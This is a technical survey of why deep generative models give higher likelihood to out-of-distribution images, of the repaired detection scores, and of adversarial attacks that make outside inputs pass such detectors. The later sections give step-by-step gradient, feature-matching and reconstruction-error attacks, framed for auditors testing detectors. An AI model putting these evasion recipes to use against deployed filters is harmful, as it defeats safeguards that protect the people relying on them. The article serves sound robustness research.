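Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) reported in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that Glow, a normalizing flow, gave higher likelihood to images from another dataset than to held-out images from its own. They trained it on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. Held-out CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.39. Fewer bits mean higher likelihood, and over an image's 3,072 values the difference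 adds up to about 3,300 bits in favour of the house numbers. A second Glow, trained on FashionMNIST's small grey pictures of clothing, averaged 2.96 bits per dimension on its own test images and 1.83 on MNIST's handwritten digits.

The same thing happened with an autoregressive model and a variational autoencoder. The whole histogram of house-number scores was shifted, so a few odd images did not cause the gap. It was there throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped, and averaging five separately trained models did not help either. But a Glow trained on house numbers correctly gives CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood, so the failure occurs in only one direction. Serrà and colleagues measured an AUROC of 8.3% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, which means that the house number gets the more normal score in about 92 of 100 random pairs. Rejecting high likelihoods instead would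 catch the house numbers but let noise through.

### Which images the models favour

Nalisnick and colleagues' own explanation concerns variance. They approximate log p(x) by a quadratic around the average image, which is nearly the same for both datasets. The expected difference in log-likelihood between house numbers and photographs is then

½ · Tr[H · (Σ_SVHN − Σ_CIFAR)]

where Σ is the covariance of each dataset's pixel values, H holds the second derivatives of log p at the average image, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. If log p curves downwards, H is negative, and the dataset with the smaller variance gets the higher likelihood. For a restricted Glow that changes volume by the same factor everywhere, they work this out as

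(12.3·a₁² + 6.5·a₂² + 14.5·a₃²) / (2σ²)

The three numbers are how much CIFAR-10's variance exceeds SVHN's in the red, green and blue channels, the a's depend on the network's weights, and σ² is the variance of the flow's Gaussian. Squares are never negative, so on this approximation no setting of the weights would give the photographs a higher likelihood than the house numbers. As predicted, the restricted Glow gave the house numbers the higher likelihood. In a further test, moving every pixel towards mid-grey, which shrinks the variance, raised the likelihood of both datasets.

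They call the approximation crude. It holds only near the average image. The formula includes the weights that mix colour channels but not those of the much larger networks that predict shifts. It also requires the two datasets to have equal averages. MNIST digits sit on black backgrounds, far from CIFAR-10's average, yet Serrà and colleagues found that a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 almost always gives them higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images, with an AUROC of 0.1%.

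Serrà and colleagues explain the pattern by complexity, which they measured as an image's size after lossless compression with formats such as PNG. Across a dozen datasets, the correlation between this size and the log-likelihood under CIFAR-10 models was below −0.9. They note that detection would hardly change if the compressed size replaced the generative model. In a controlled test, they averaged the colours of a noise image over larger and larger square blocks, and the likelihood rose at each step. This test does not separate complexity from variance, because averaging a k-by-k block of independent values also divides their variance by k². Greying an image does not separate them either, because it leaves fewer distinct values and so makes the image compress better.

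The two accounts may describe the same thing in different coordinates. *Machine Learning* connects the paradox to the directions in which the data vary least. These directions dominate the likelihood because density falls off fastest along them. In photographs, one such direction is the difference between two neighbouring pixels. A smooth image has differences near zero everywhere, so it lies close to the peak of the density in thousands of these directions, whatever its overall brightness.

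A third explanation is that an input's background dominates its likelihood. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) argue for this in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, where they treat an input as a mixture of background and meaningful content. For a PixelCNN++ trained on images of clothing, the share of black pixels in an image had a correlation of 0.85 with its log-likelihood. They found a similar effect in a model of bacterial DNA trained on ten classes known before 2011, which separated those classes from ones discovered after 2016 with an AUROC of only 62.6%. The model's likelihoods depended heavily on the proportion of the letters G and C in a sequence, which can be the same in bacteria that are only distantly related.

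#### Why flows learn this

Variance, complexity and background all describe which inputs get high scores. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked for the cause inside the network. Flows such as Glow consist of coupling layers. Each layer leaves one part of the image, u, unchanged and uses it to transform the rest, v:

v → (v + t(u)) · exp(s(u))

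The layer adds the sum of the values s(u) to the log-likelihood, so training rewards large s. But large s also magnifies whatever remains of v after the shift, which pushes the result into the tail of the Gaussian. A large s therefore raises the likelihood overall only where −t(u) is close to v, which means the network can predict the hidden pixels from the visible ones. With the usual checkerboard pattern, the visible pixels are the hidden pixels' immediate neighbours. Copying a neighbour works as well on a digit or a house number as on a shirt, and it works best on a flat background.

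Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by making the copying harder. They first hid whole halves of the image in turn. The flow could still copy, because its first layer encoded information about the top half in the bottom half and the next layer decoded it. They then added a narrow bottleneck to the prediction networks. With 50 or fewer dimensions in it, a flow trained on clothing gave clothing a much higher likelihood than digits. The same change helped a flow trained on faces, but house numbers still got a slightly higher likelihood than faces.

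The mechanism is specific to coupling layers, and Kirichenko and colleagues only conjecture that other flows behave similarly. Autoregressive models also predict pixels from nearby pixels, so the idea applies easily to them. The equivalent in a variational autoencoder is less clear.

### High density without any samples

The CIFAR-10 models never generate house numbers, even though they assign them such high likelihoods. Figures from Nalisnick and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how rarely they should. A Glow trained on house numbers needs 2.06 bits per dimension for them, which suggests at most about 2⁶³²⁰ plausible house-number images. The CIFAR-10 model gives each a probability of around 2⁻⁷³⁴⁰, so their total probability is about 2⁻¹⁰²⁰, or 10⁻³⁰⁷. Moving that probability to the photographs would improve their likelihood by one part in 10³⁰⁷, so maximum likelihood provides practically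 no incentive to do so.

Researchers disagree about whether this density is a mistake.

#### The typical set

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that the density may be fine and the detection rule wrong. In a standard Gaussian with d dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie at a distance of about √d from it. In 3,072 dimensions that is about 55, and a sample near the centre essentially never occurs. The region where samples do occur is the typical set, and the log-density there is close to its average. A detector should then reject inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. For a batch of M inputs, their two-sided test computes

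| (1/M) · Σ −log p(xₘ) − H |

where H is the average of −log p(x) over the training set, and rejects the batch if the result exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold by drawing many batches from held-out normal data.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the test flagged every batch of ten house-number images but only 42 percent of batches of two. Kirichenko and colleagues object that real inputs rarely arrive in batches that are either all normal or all abnormal. Larger batches also don't always help. When Glow was trained on celebrity faces, CIFAR-10 images had almost the same distribution of likelihoods as the faces, so even comparing whole datasets could not have told them apart.

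The Gaussian picture also fits the numbers poorly. The log-density at the centre of a Gaussian exceeds the average by exactly half a natural-log unit per dimension, or 0.72 bits. The log-density of house numbers exceeds that of photographs by 1.07 bits per dimension, and images of a single constant colour, which Nalisnick and colleagues scored at 0.59 bits per dimension, exceed photographs by nearly 2.9. The house numbers also do not lie nearer the centre of Glow's own Gaussian. In the 2018 experiments, the Gaussian term of the likelihood slightly favoured the photographs, and the house numbers' whole advantage came from the volume term. Typicality does not depend on the distribution being Gaussian, but the shell around the centre that makes the idea intuitive does not appear here.

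#### Errors in the model

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021), Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath reject the typical-set account. It implies that the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs has high density at house numbers, so collecting enough photographs would eventually produce one. They find it far more plausible that the two kinds of image do not overlap. If so, a perfect model would give house numbers zero density and plain likelihood would detect all of them, so the density that trained models give them must be an error. This also answers Le Lan and Dinh's objection about coordinates, because zero density stays zero in any coordinates.

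A small error can make a model assign higher likelihood to images outside the data than to normal ones. Suppose there are a million equally likely normal images and 10,000 outside ones, and a model wrongly moves 1 percent of the probability onto the outside ones. Each outside image is now slightly more probable than any normal image, but the average log-likelihood of normal data has fallen by only 0.01. With 100 outside images, moving 0.01 percent of the probability is enough. There are far fewer smooth images than textured ones, so we would expect such errors on smooth images.

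*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) had already attributed the problem to a poor fit. In its example, the best-fitting Gaussian peaks at 0, although the data are hardly ever near 0. Experiments show that better solutions exist. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another. Zhang and colleagues did the same with PixelCNN++, and the normal images kept a high likelihood. Ordinary training does not find these solutions, and finding them this way requires the outside images.

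In this view, the typicality test works because it treats unusually high scores as suspicious, which compensates for the model's known fault of putting too much density on smooth images. Zhang and colleagues give an example where both plain likelihood and the two-sided test fail. They move each sample from a two-dimensional Gaussian onto a diagonal line, keeping its distance from the centre. The new data look nothing like the old, but their log-densities have exactly the same distribution, so no score computed from log p alone can separate the two better than chance.

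If the distributions do overlap, a wrong model can detect outside data better than the right one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives an example in which normal data come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and outside data from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The model with mean 0 is exact and has the highest likelihood, and its AUROC works out at 85.5%. A model with its mean far below 0 is badly wrong, but its AUROC approaches 92.1% because it no longer mistakes low normal values for abnormal ones.

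#### Data with fewer dimensions

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, agree with Zhang and colleagues that photographs and house numbers do not overlap, and offer an explanation of why the error goes in one direction. Images of a given kind lie near a surface with fewer dimensions than the pixel space, and simpler images lie near a surface with fewer still. In their three-dimensional example, most of the probability lies in a disc of width σ and thickness ε, and a tiny share δ lies in a needle of length σ and thickness ε elsewhere. The density is higher at the needle's centre than at the disc's whenever ε is less than about σδ. If σ is 1, δ is one in a million and ε is one in a billion, the needle is a thousand times as dense, although only one sample in a million comes from it. If the outside data filled more dimensions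 than the normal data, a high density there would require a lot of probability, and the model would start to generate samples like the outside data.

Kamkari and colleagues nevertheless dispute that a poor fit is to blame. Their models also gave outside images a higher likelihood than the models' own generated samples, and a model fits its own samples perfectly. This shows that a region can have high density and negligible probability even when the score describes the distribution exactly. It does not show that photographs have such a distribution, and they take the true density at house numbers to be about zero. But their result does rule out fixing the score just by making generated images match real ones more closely. A diffusion model they trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 6.4% against house numbers, no better than the flows of 2018.

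### Repairing the score

Serrà and colleagues subtract the complexity. If L(x) is the compressed size in bits per dimension, their score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

where a high value marks an outside input. A compressor that spends L bits on an image acts like a general-purpose model that gives it probability 2⁻ᴸ, so S compares two likelihoods. A smooth image scores well under both, and the advantage cancels. With Glow, the AUROC for house numbers rose from 8.3% to 95.0%. The improvement for more similar images is harder to judge. For CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs much like CIFAR-10, it rose from 58.2% to 73.6%, but with the same score the held-out CIFAR-10 photographs, which should be at 50%, reached 61.8%. Part of what S detects is therefore whether an image was in the training set.

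Ren and colleagues train the comparison model instead. Their likelihood ratio is

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

where p₀ is a network of the same design trained on corrupted copies of the data, typically with 10 to 20 percent of the values replaced at random. The corruption destroys the content but leaves the background statistics, so subtraction should leave only the content. A low value marks an outside input. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN the AUROC rose from 9.5% to 93.1%, and on the bacterial DNA from 62.6% to 75.5%. They chose the amount of corruption with the help of other outside data, such as greyed CIFAR-10 photographs, so the method is not quite free of assumptions about what lies outside. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, defend such ratios as the principled method and not a mere repair. It is the same ratio that Le Lan and Dinh recommend,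 with the corrupted photographs standing in for everything that is not a photograph.

Kamkari and colleagues keep the likelihood threshold and add a second one on the local dimension. They estimate this dimension in a flow by counting the directions in which a small change to the code z changes the image more than negligibly. An input passes only if both its likelihood and its local dimension are high. They also ran the two older repairs on the same flows, including on pairs where likelihood alone already works. The table gives AUROCs in percent.

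| Normal data | Outside data | Plain likelihood | Complexity correction | Likelihood ratio | Likelihood and dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Digits | 7.3 | 93.9 | 66.6 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 6.3 | 83.5 | 29.9 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 39.1 | 47.9 | 39.6 | 65.5 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98.7 | 77.1 | 30.2 | 98.7 |
| House numbers | Faces | 99.6 | 63.9 | 9.9 | 99.6 |

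The last two rows matter most when choosing a score. Researchers usually leave out such pairs because they are easy, yet both older repairs do much worse on them than no repair. The likelihood ratio also does far worse on CIFAR-10 against house numbers than the 93.1% that Ren and colleagues report, probably because they used an autoregressive model and Kamkari and colleagues used a flow. The final column somewhat overstates performance, since it assumes the best pair of thresholds for each rate of false alarms, which one can't know without examples of outside inputs. Even with that advantage, faces remain difficult. A normalized autoencoder, an energy-based model designed for detection that sacrifices some image quality, reached 88.7% on them.

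### Detectors since 2024

Diffusion models provide another score. The detector adds noise to an input, has the model remove it, and measures how far the result is from the original. A model trained on photographs should restore photographs best. In Kamkari and colleagues' tests, a version that compares the images using a separately trained network had an AUROC of 87.6% at distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers.

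Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, prove that this score can fail for the same reason as likelihood. Let the noisy input be α·x + β·(noise), and suppose the denoiser is ideal for normal data. The average error on outside inputs minus the average error on normal ones is then

(V_out − V_in) + (β⁴/α²) · E‖∇log p_t − ∇log q_t‖²

V_out is the error that would remain on outside inputs even with a denoiser made for them, and V_in is the same for normal inputs. The second term is never negative and measures the extra error from using the wrong denoiser; p_t and q_t are the densities of noisy normal data and noisy outside data. If the outside images are much easier to denoise, as smooth ones are, the first term is negative and can outweigh the second. The detector then rates the outside images as more normal than normal images.

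DUO therefore adds a second measurement. It nudges the noisy input in random directions, measures how strongly an intermediate layer's features respond, and adds up the largest components of the response. It then standardises this sensitivity and the reconstruction error using normal data, and takes a weighted average of the two. It chooses the layer that best distinguishes normal images from rotated and flipped copies, so it needs no outside data.

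On the main benchmark of twelve dataset pairs, DUO's average AUROC is about 6 percentage points above that of EigenScore, the best earlier method there, and DUO runs more than 30 times as fast. EigenScore measures how uncertain the denoiser remains about the clean image, and in which directions. A third 2026 detector, GEPC, checks whether the denoiser treats transformed copies of an image consistently, and others follow an input's path as the noise changes. The benchmark uses ordinary datasets, with no inputs chosen to defeat the detector. Using several numbers may make a detector harder to fool than using one, but DUO's final score is still a single number that depends on the pixels, so an attacker can try to lower it.

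Other recent work looks at the noise, or code, into which a flow converts an image. When a flow trained on clothing encoded a digit, Kirichenko and colleagues could still recognise the digit's outlines in the code, although the density of such a code may be unremarkable. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, started from the typical set and arrived at a test of this kind, which rejects an input if its transformed version does not look like white noise. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, apply goodness-of-fit tests to the codes of continuous flows. Their method judges single inputs, keeps the false-alarm rate at a chosen level and, they report, has no bias towards simple images.

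In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim (2026) perturbs each input before scoring it, more strongly the less it resembles a stored set of normal examples. Normal inputs then receive higher likelihoods than abnormal ones. This holds even when the flow receives only meaningless noise in place of the image. The flow then has no information about the image, so the correct ordering must come from the comparison with the stored examples. An auditor should therefore attack the measure of resemblance rather than the flow.

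#### Likelihood of learned features

One can also model the features that another network extracts from an image, instead of its pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues took a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fitted flows to the 1,792 features it computes for each image. Flows trained on the features of faces or of house numbers rejected the other datasets almost perfectly. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 features reached 73% against house numbers, which is mediocre but better than chance. The features have more than half as many dimensions as the pixels, so high dimension alone cannot explain the failure on pixels.

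A simpler version fits one Gaussian to the features of each class and measures an input's distance to the nearest one. Ren and colleagues tested it with classifiers trained on their own normal data. It reached 94.2% for clothing against digits but 52.5% on bacterial DNA, hardly better than guessing. Features help if they capture the difference that matters, and a network trained to tell known bacteria apart doesn't need to learn what distinguishes them from unknown ones. None of these figures involve attacked inputs.

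### Passing without an attack

An attacker who may submit any outside image can most easily pass a plain likelihood threshold by choosing a simple image. A detector that rejects the least likely 5 percent of CIFAR-10 photographs will reject hardly any house numbers, digits or plain-coloured images. The same might happen by accident in a factory, where a missing component can leave a smooth surface that scores as more normal than the component would. If an outside image already passed before anyone changed it, the attack should not get credit when it passes afterwards, so an auditor also needs the AUROC on the same starting images before the attack.

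An attacker who has to start from a rejected image can smooth it or lower its contrast without access to the model. Reducing contrast by 6 percent moves no colour value by more than 8, the budget that Pope and colleagues allowed. Under a Gaussian density centred on mid-grey, this would add about 270 bits to the log-likelihood of an image at the typical distance from the centre, and more to one further out. Averaging noise over blocks of two by two pixels far exceeds that budget, but the result is still noise. An audit that tests only small changes to each pixel would miss this change.

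The two-sided test stops the simplest of these tricks, a plain grey image, because its likelihood is far higher than a typical photograph's. But noise can still pass. At full contrast it is less likely than a photograph, and lowering the contrast to zero turns it into plain grey, which is much more likely. A flow's density changes continuously with its input, so at some contrast in between, the noise must score exactly like an average photograph and pass the test. No model can encode uniform noise over k brightness levels in fewer than log₂ k bits per value on average. For a model that averages 3.46 bits per value on photographs, the noise that passes would therefore typically span no more than about 11 of the 256 levels, and to a person it would look like a grey square with a faint grain.

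## Running the attack and checking that it was strong enough

Lowering the contrast of a noise image requires no knowledge of the model, but it uses most of the budget on changes that hardly raise the likelihood. An attacker who can compute gradients does far better. If the density is Gaussian, the best attack has a formula, which shows where the gains in likelihood come from and gives an auditor a known answer to test attack code against.

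### The best attack on a Gaussian

Suppose the model is a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix K, and the attacker starts from an input x at an offset u = x − μ from the mean. The eigenvectors of K are directions in which the data vary independently. If uᵢ is the offset along direction i and λᵢ is the variance there, then −log p(x) is, up to a constant, the penalty

Σ uᵢ² / (2λᵢ)

With an L2 budget of ε, the attacker looks for the change δ that minimises Σ (uᵢ + δᵢ)² / (2λᵢ) while Σ δᵢ² stays at or below ε². Adding the constraint with a multiplier η/2 and setting the derivative with respect to δᵢ to zero gives (uᵢ + δᵢ)/λᵢ + ηδᵢ = 0, and hence

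δᵢ = −uᵢ / (1 + ηλᵢ)

η takes the value that makes the length of δ equal to the budget ε, unless the budget is large enough to reach the mean, in which case η is zero and the attacker moves the input there. The attack removes a share 1/(1 + ηλᵢ) of the offset in each direction, which is nearly all of it where the variance is small and very little where the variance is large. Pope and colleagues derive a similar formula for the change that most lowers a normal input's likelihood, and reversing the objective in their derivation gives the one here.

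For example, let the variances be 1 and 0.01, the offset (2, 1) and the budget 1. The penalty starts at 2 + 50 = 52, almost all of it from the low-variance direction. The length condition gives η ≈ 5.35, so the best change is about (−0.31, −0.95), which leaves an offset of (1.69, 0.05) and a penalty of 1.55. The attacker has covered less than half of the distance to the mean but has gained about 50 nats (units of the natural logarithm), which multiplies the density by about e⁵⁰. If both variances were 1, the attacker would gain only 1.7 nats with the same budget. The direction of the change also matters. With the original variances, moving a distance of 1 straight toward the mean would leave a penalty of 15.9, whereas a single step of the same length along the gradient would leave 1.96.

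The offset remaining after the attack is uᵢ·λᵢ/(λᵢ + 1/η). This is the output of the Wiener filter, the best linear estimate of a signal with variance λᵢ from a copy containing noise of variance 1/η. The best attack therefore denoises the outside input as if it were a normal input with added noise. In photographs, the low-variance directions are mostly fine differences between neighbouring pixels, so the attack smooths these and leaves the large shapes alone.

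It also explains why purifying an input by raising its likelihood, as *PixelDefend* (2017) proposed, can backfire. Cao, Lin and Chen (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, tested a similar defence by placing a diffusion model that adds noise and removes it again in front of a detector for faulty toothbrushes. The AUROC on unattacked images fell from 93.6% with 5 of the model's 1,000 noise steps to 36.4% with 300, because the purifier had repaired the defects before the images reached the detector.

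### Gradient ascent on the likelihood

A deep model has no such formula, so the attacker increases the log-likelihood in small steps. With an L∞ budget, projected gradient ascent works as follows.

1. Choose an input x that the detector rejects, and record its score.
2. Add a random change within the budget.
3. Compute the gradient of log p at the current input.
4. Move every value by a fixed amount α, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
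5. Bring any value that is more than ε from its original, or outside the range from 0 to 255, back to the nearest permitted value.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 N times and keep the most likely input found on the way, which need not be the last.
7. Start again from other random changes and keep the best result.
8. Round it to whole numbers within the budget and score it with the detector's own code.

With an L2 budget, step 4 moves the input by a distance α along the gradient, and step 5 shrinks the total change to length ε if it is longer. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) sets α to 2.5·ε/N in its comparison of different numbers of steps. This lets a value cross the whole permitted range, which is 2ε wide, with steps to spare.

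Moving by a fixed amount also avoids a problem with the raw gradient. In the Gaussian example, the density curves a hundred times more sharply in one direction than in the other. Plain gradient ascent with a step factor above 0.02 would overshoot further each time in the sharp direction, and any smaller factor would make progress slow in the other. Step 7 is needed because the search could get stuck on a deep model at a local optimum that isn't global. This can't happen on a Gaussian, where the search minimises a convex function over a convex set.

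#### What changes from model to model

For a normalizing flow, backpropagating through both terms of the likelihood formula gives the exact gradient and takes about as much compute as a training step on one image. The only complication is dequantization: if the detector adds random noise to the colour values before scoring, the attacker should average over several draws of the noise.

Attacking a variational autoencoder takes more averaging, because the detector estimates the ELBO from a few randomly drawn codes, which makes both the estimate and its gradient noisy. An input may also score well on the codes drawn during the attack but worse on others, so the final score needs to be computed on newly drawn codes.

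An autoregressive model generates images slowly but scores them quickly, because the values in an existing image are all known and the network can predict them in one pass. If the model treats the 256 brightness levels as separate categories, a value has a gradient as context for later values but none as the target of its own prediction. Models that put a smooth curve over the levels do not have this problem. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) describes a successful gradient attack on a PixelCNN that averages 3.02 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10.

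In the DNA model of Ren and colleagues, each position holds one of the letters A, C, G and T, so an attacker can't make arbitrarily small changes, and the natural budget is the number of letters replaced. A sequence of 250 letters has only 750 possible single replacements, so the attacker can score all of them, keep the best and repeat. This greedy search can miss pairs of replacements that help only when made together. For longer sequences, the attacker can use the gradient with respect to the encoded letters to help choose which replacements to try first.

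Diffusion models are the most expensive to attack. Ordinary backpropagation through the ODE solver has to store the intermediate results of every network call. Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile Reconstruction*, avoid this with the adjoint method. If v is the velocity that the ODE prescribes and a is the gradient of the final result with respect to the state at time t, then

da/dt = −aᵀ · ∂v/∂x

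Solving this equation backwards from the end of the path to the image gives the gradient, and the memory used does not grow with the number of solver steps. The time still grows, because every step of the attack solves both equations. A likelihood takes more computation than the reconstructions that Jiang and colleagues attacked, because it also includes the change of volume along the path, and the gradient of that change involves second derivatives of the network.

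An attacker may be able to save computation by using the network's noise prediction, which at a low noise level is an estimate of the gradient of log p, up to a negative factor. Following this estimate takes one network call per step, and the attacker computes the full likelihood only at the end. The estimate need not match the gradient of the likelihood that the detector uses, so an auditor who relied on this method alone could overrate the detector.

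### Noise images under Glow

Pope and colleagues used Glow for their attack on noise images, with a budget of 8 colour levels. Uniform noise normally scores around 11 or 12 bits per dimension under a model of CIFAR-10 photographs. After the attack it scored 4.2, a gain of roughly 7 bits per dimension, or over 20,000 bits for the whole image. Reducing the contrast within the same budget would gain about 270 bits under the Gaussian assumption of the previous section.

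Pope and colleagues call the attacked scores on par with those of normal images, but they are still 0.8 bits per dimension worse than the photographs' average of 3.4. A counting argument, which is not in their paper, shows that no attack with this budget could have closed the gap. Let D be 3,072, the number of values in an image. Probabilities add up to at most one, so a model can give at most 2^(b·D) images a score of b bits per dimension or lower. If the attacker may change each value by a whole number of levels up to 8, each of those images can be reached from at most 17^D starting images, which is about 2^(4.09·D). At most about 2^((b + 4.09)·D) starting images can therefore reach a score of b. Noise is equally likely to be any of the 2^(8·D) possible images, so practically no noise image can reach b if b + 4.09 is less than 8. For the photographs' average of 3.4, the sum is 7.49.

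The limit for typical noise is thus 3.91 bits per dimension for any model, and Pope and colleagues came within 0.3 bits of it. To reach 3.4, an attacker would need a budget of at least 12 levels. The argument doesn't set a limit for other starting images, because house numbers and other photographs from outside the data are such a tiny fraction of all images that every one of them could be an exception.

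They show results of this kind only for individual images. Their tables give averages for the opposite attack, which lowers the likelihood of normal photographs, and there the effect is far larger:

| Budget (colour levels) | Average bits per dimension of attacked CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 14 |
| 4 | 320 |
| 8 | 2,000,000 |

The Gaussian example shows the same asymmetry. From the offset (2, 1), the into-distribution attack can lower the penalty by at most 52, because the penalty cannot go below zero. An attacker who uses the same budget of 1 to move away from the mean raises it by 150, and this rise grows without limit as the variance shrinks. The table is therefore little evidence of how easily outside inputs pass as normal. Pope and colleagues also found that repeated evaluations of the same model disagreed at budgets of 8 and above, partly because of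 the dequantization noise, so the table's last row is only approximate.

### Aiming for a normal score

An attack that maximises the likelihood may fail a two-sided typicality test by pushing the likelihood above the range the test accepts. The attacker can avoid this by stopping earlier, while the likelihood is still within that range.

Suppose log p(x) is below the band and log p(x + δ) is above it, for some δ within the budget. The inputs x + tδ, with t between 0 and 1, are all within the budget too, because tδ is never longer than δ, and their colours are all in the valid range. If the log-likelihood is continuous, as it is for a flow, it takes every value between log p(x) and log p(x + δ) along this path, including the average for normal data. The attacker can find a t that gives this average by repeatedly halving the interval, which after 20 steps is about a millionth wide. Rounding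 to whole colour levels shifts the log-likelihood slightly, but the attacker can correct that by changing a few individual values.

For smooth images, such as house numbers, the attacker has to lower the likelihood instead. A house number has to become less likely by about 1.07 bits per dimension to score like an average photograph under Glow. In the table, a budget of one level made photographs less likely by 2.9 bits. Nobody has reported this attack on house numbers, but it would probably need a very small budget. Noise is harder to disguise. At a budget of 8 it cannot reach the average score of a photograph, so a two-sided test with a narrow band would reject it.

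Liang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithm for Out-of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder*, tested the idea of aiming for a chosen score. They trained Glow on faces, then altered a picture of a coloured spiral to match the likelihood of each of 160 real faces in turn. The scores of the spirals and the faces then had almost identical distributions, so testing a whole batch of spirals would not detect them either. The same attack on the complexity-corrected score of Serrà and colleagues left an AUROC of 50.0%. It works even though the size of a compressed file has no useful gradient, because changes in the likelihood can offset whatever the file size contributes. Their L2 budget was generous, allowing a root-mean-square change of about 23 colour levels with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

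Some detectors set separate thresholds for two scores, as Kamkari and colleagues do for likelihood and local dimension. The continuity argument does not cover these detectors, because the path may leave one score's accepted range before it enters the other's. The attacker then has to optimise both scores together. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* similarly combined a classifier's error and the PixelCNN likelihood in one objective. The resulting images fooled the classifier and were more likely under the PixelCNN than the original photographs.

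### Matching a normal input's features

Many detectors first compress an image into a short list of features and compute their score from those. Liang and colleagues attack the compression step itself. They choose a normal image x_in and an outside image x_out, and use PGD to minimise

‖f(x_out + δ) − f(x_in)‖²

where f is the network that computes the features. If the features match exactly, every score computed from them matches too, whether it is a distance, a classifier's confidence or the exact likelihood of the features under a flow. The attacker does not even have to know which one the detector uses.

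They tried this on ResNet-18, an image classifier that reduces the 150,528 values of a photograph to 512 features. They changed a chest X-ray, a lung scan or noise to match the features of 1,000 ordinary photographs, mostly with an average error below 0.1 percent of the largest feature. The medical images needed a root-mean-square change of about 3 colour levels and the noise about 13. A detector that used the classifier's confidence had an AUROC of 50% on the changed noise and about 64% on the changed medical images.

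Liang and colleagues explain this by the pigeonhole principle. There are vastly more images than possible feature lists, so many images must share the same list. This doesn't show that a match lies close to a given X-ray. A better explanation is that a small change δ shifts the features by approximately J·δ, where J is the matrix of the network's derivatives. Matching the features then means solving 512 equations with 150,528 unknowns, and the attacker can choose the shortest of the many solutions. The more strongly the features respond to the pixels, the shorter that solution is, and in undefended networks they respond strongly.

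An attacker who knows the detection score can also attack it directly, by running PGD on the classifier's confidence instead of the likelihood. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) showed in *Better the Devil you Know* that the leading detectors of the time failed against such attacks. In the tests of Lyons Keenan and colleagues, a classifier trained with outlier exposure separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUROC of 99.68%, but the AUROC fell to 0.00% after 40 steps of PGD with a budget of 8 levels.

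### Detectors that reconstruct the input

An autoencoder detector compresses an input, reconstructs it and uses the reconstruction error as its score. Liang and colleagues argue that matching features fails against this kind of detector. If an X-ray is altered to have the features of a horse, the decoder produces a horse, so the reconstruction error is large and the attack is detected. They did not test this, and the argument applies only to feature matching, whereas an attacker can minimise the reconstruction error directly.

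The simplest case is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most and drops the rest. The reconstruction error is the input's distance r from the flat surface spanned by the kept directions. An attacker with an L2 budget of ε can move the input straight towards that surface, reducing the distance to r − ε, or to zero if ε is at least r. The input's distance from the training data along the surface doesn't affect the error. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) shows that autoencoders can also reconstruct inputs perfectly far from all their training data. The detector scores such an input as at least as normal as every training example, and the paper warns that attackers can aim for these regions. *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021) reports attacks on autoencoders that lowered the errors of anomalous images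 and raised those of normal images until the detector misclassified them.

Cao and colleagues extended the attack to other kinds of detectors, including their own, AdvRAD. They tested on MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of 15 products and materials, some with defects, and the attack budget was only 2 colour levels. CFlow and FastFlow fit normalizing flows to the features of a pretrained network. AnoDDPM and AdvRAD use the reconstruction error of a diffusion model. The table gives average AUROCs in percent.

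| Detector | Unattacked | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| CFlow | 96.0 | 0 |
| FastFlow | 98.5 | 2.3 |
| AnoDDPM (single denoising step) | 83.2 | 35.3 |
| AdvRAD | 93.9 | 81.1 |

These figures are not the attacked AUROC that an auditor of filters needs, because Cao and colleagues also attacked the flawless images to make them look defective. This lowers the AUROC further than the into-distribution attack alone would, by an amount that depends on the detector. For the classifier that Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained against both attacks, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 was 83.4% without an attack, 67.5% with only the outside images attacked and 48.9% with both sides attacked. Averages also hide poor results on particular kinds of image. On photographs of pills, AdvRAD fell from 94.4% to 39.0%.

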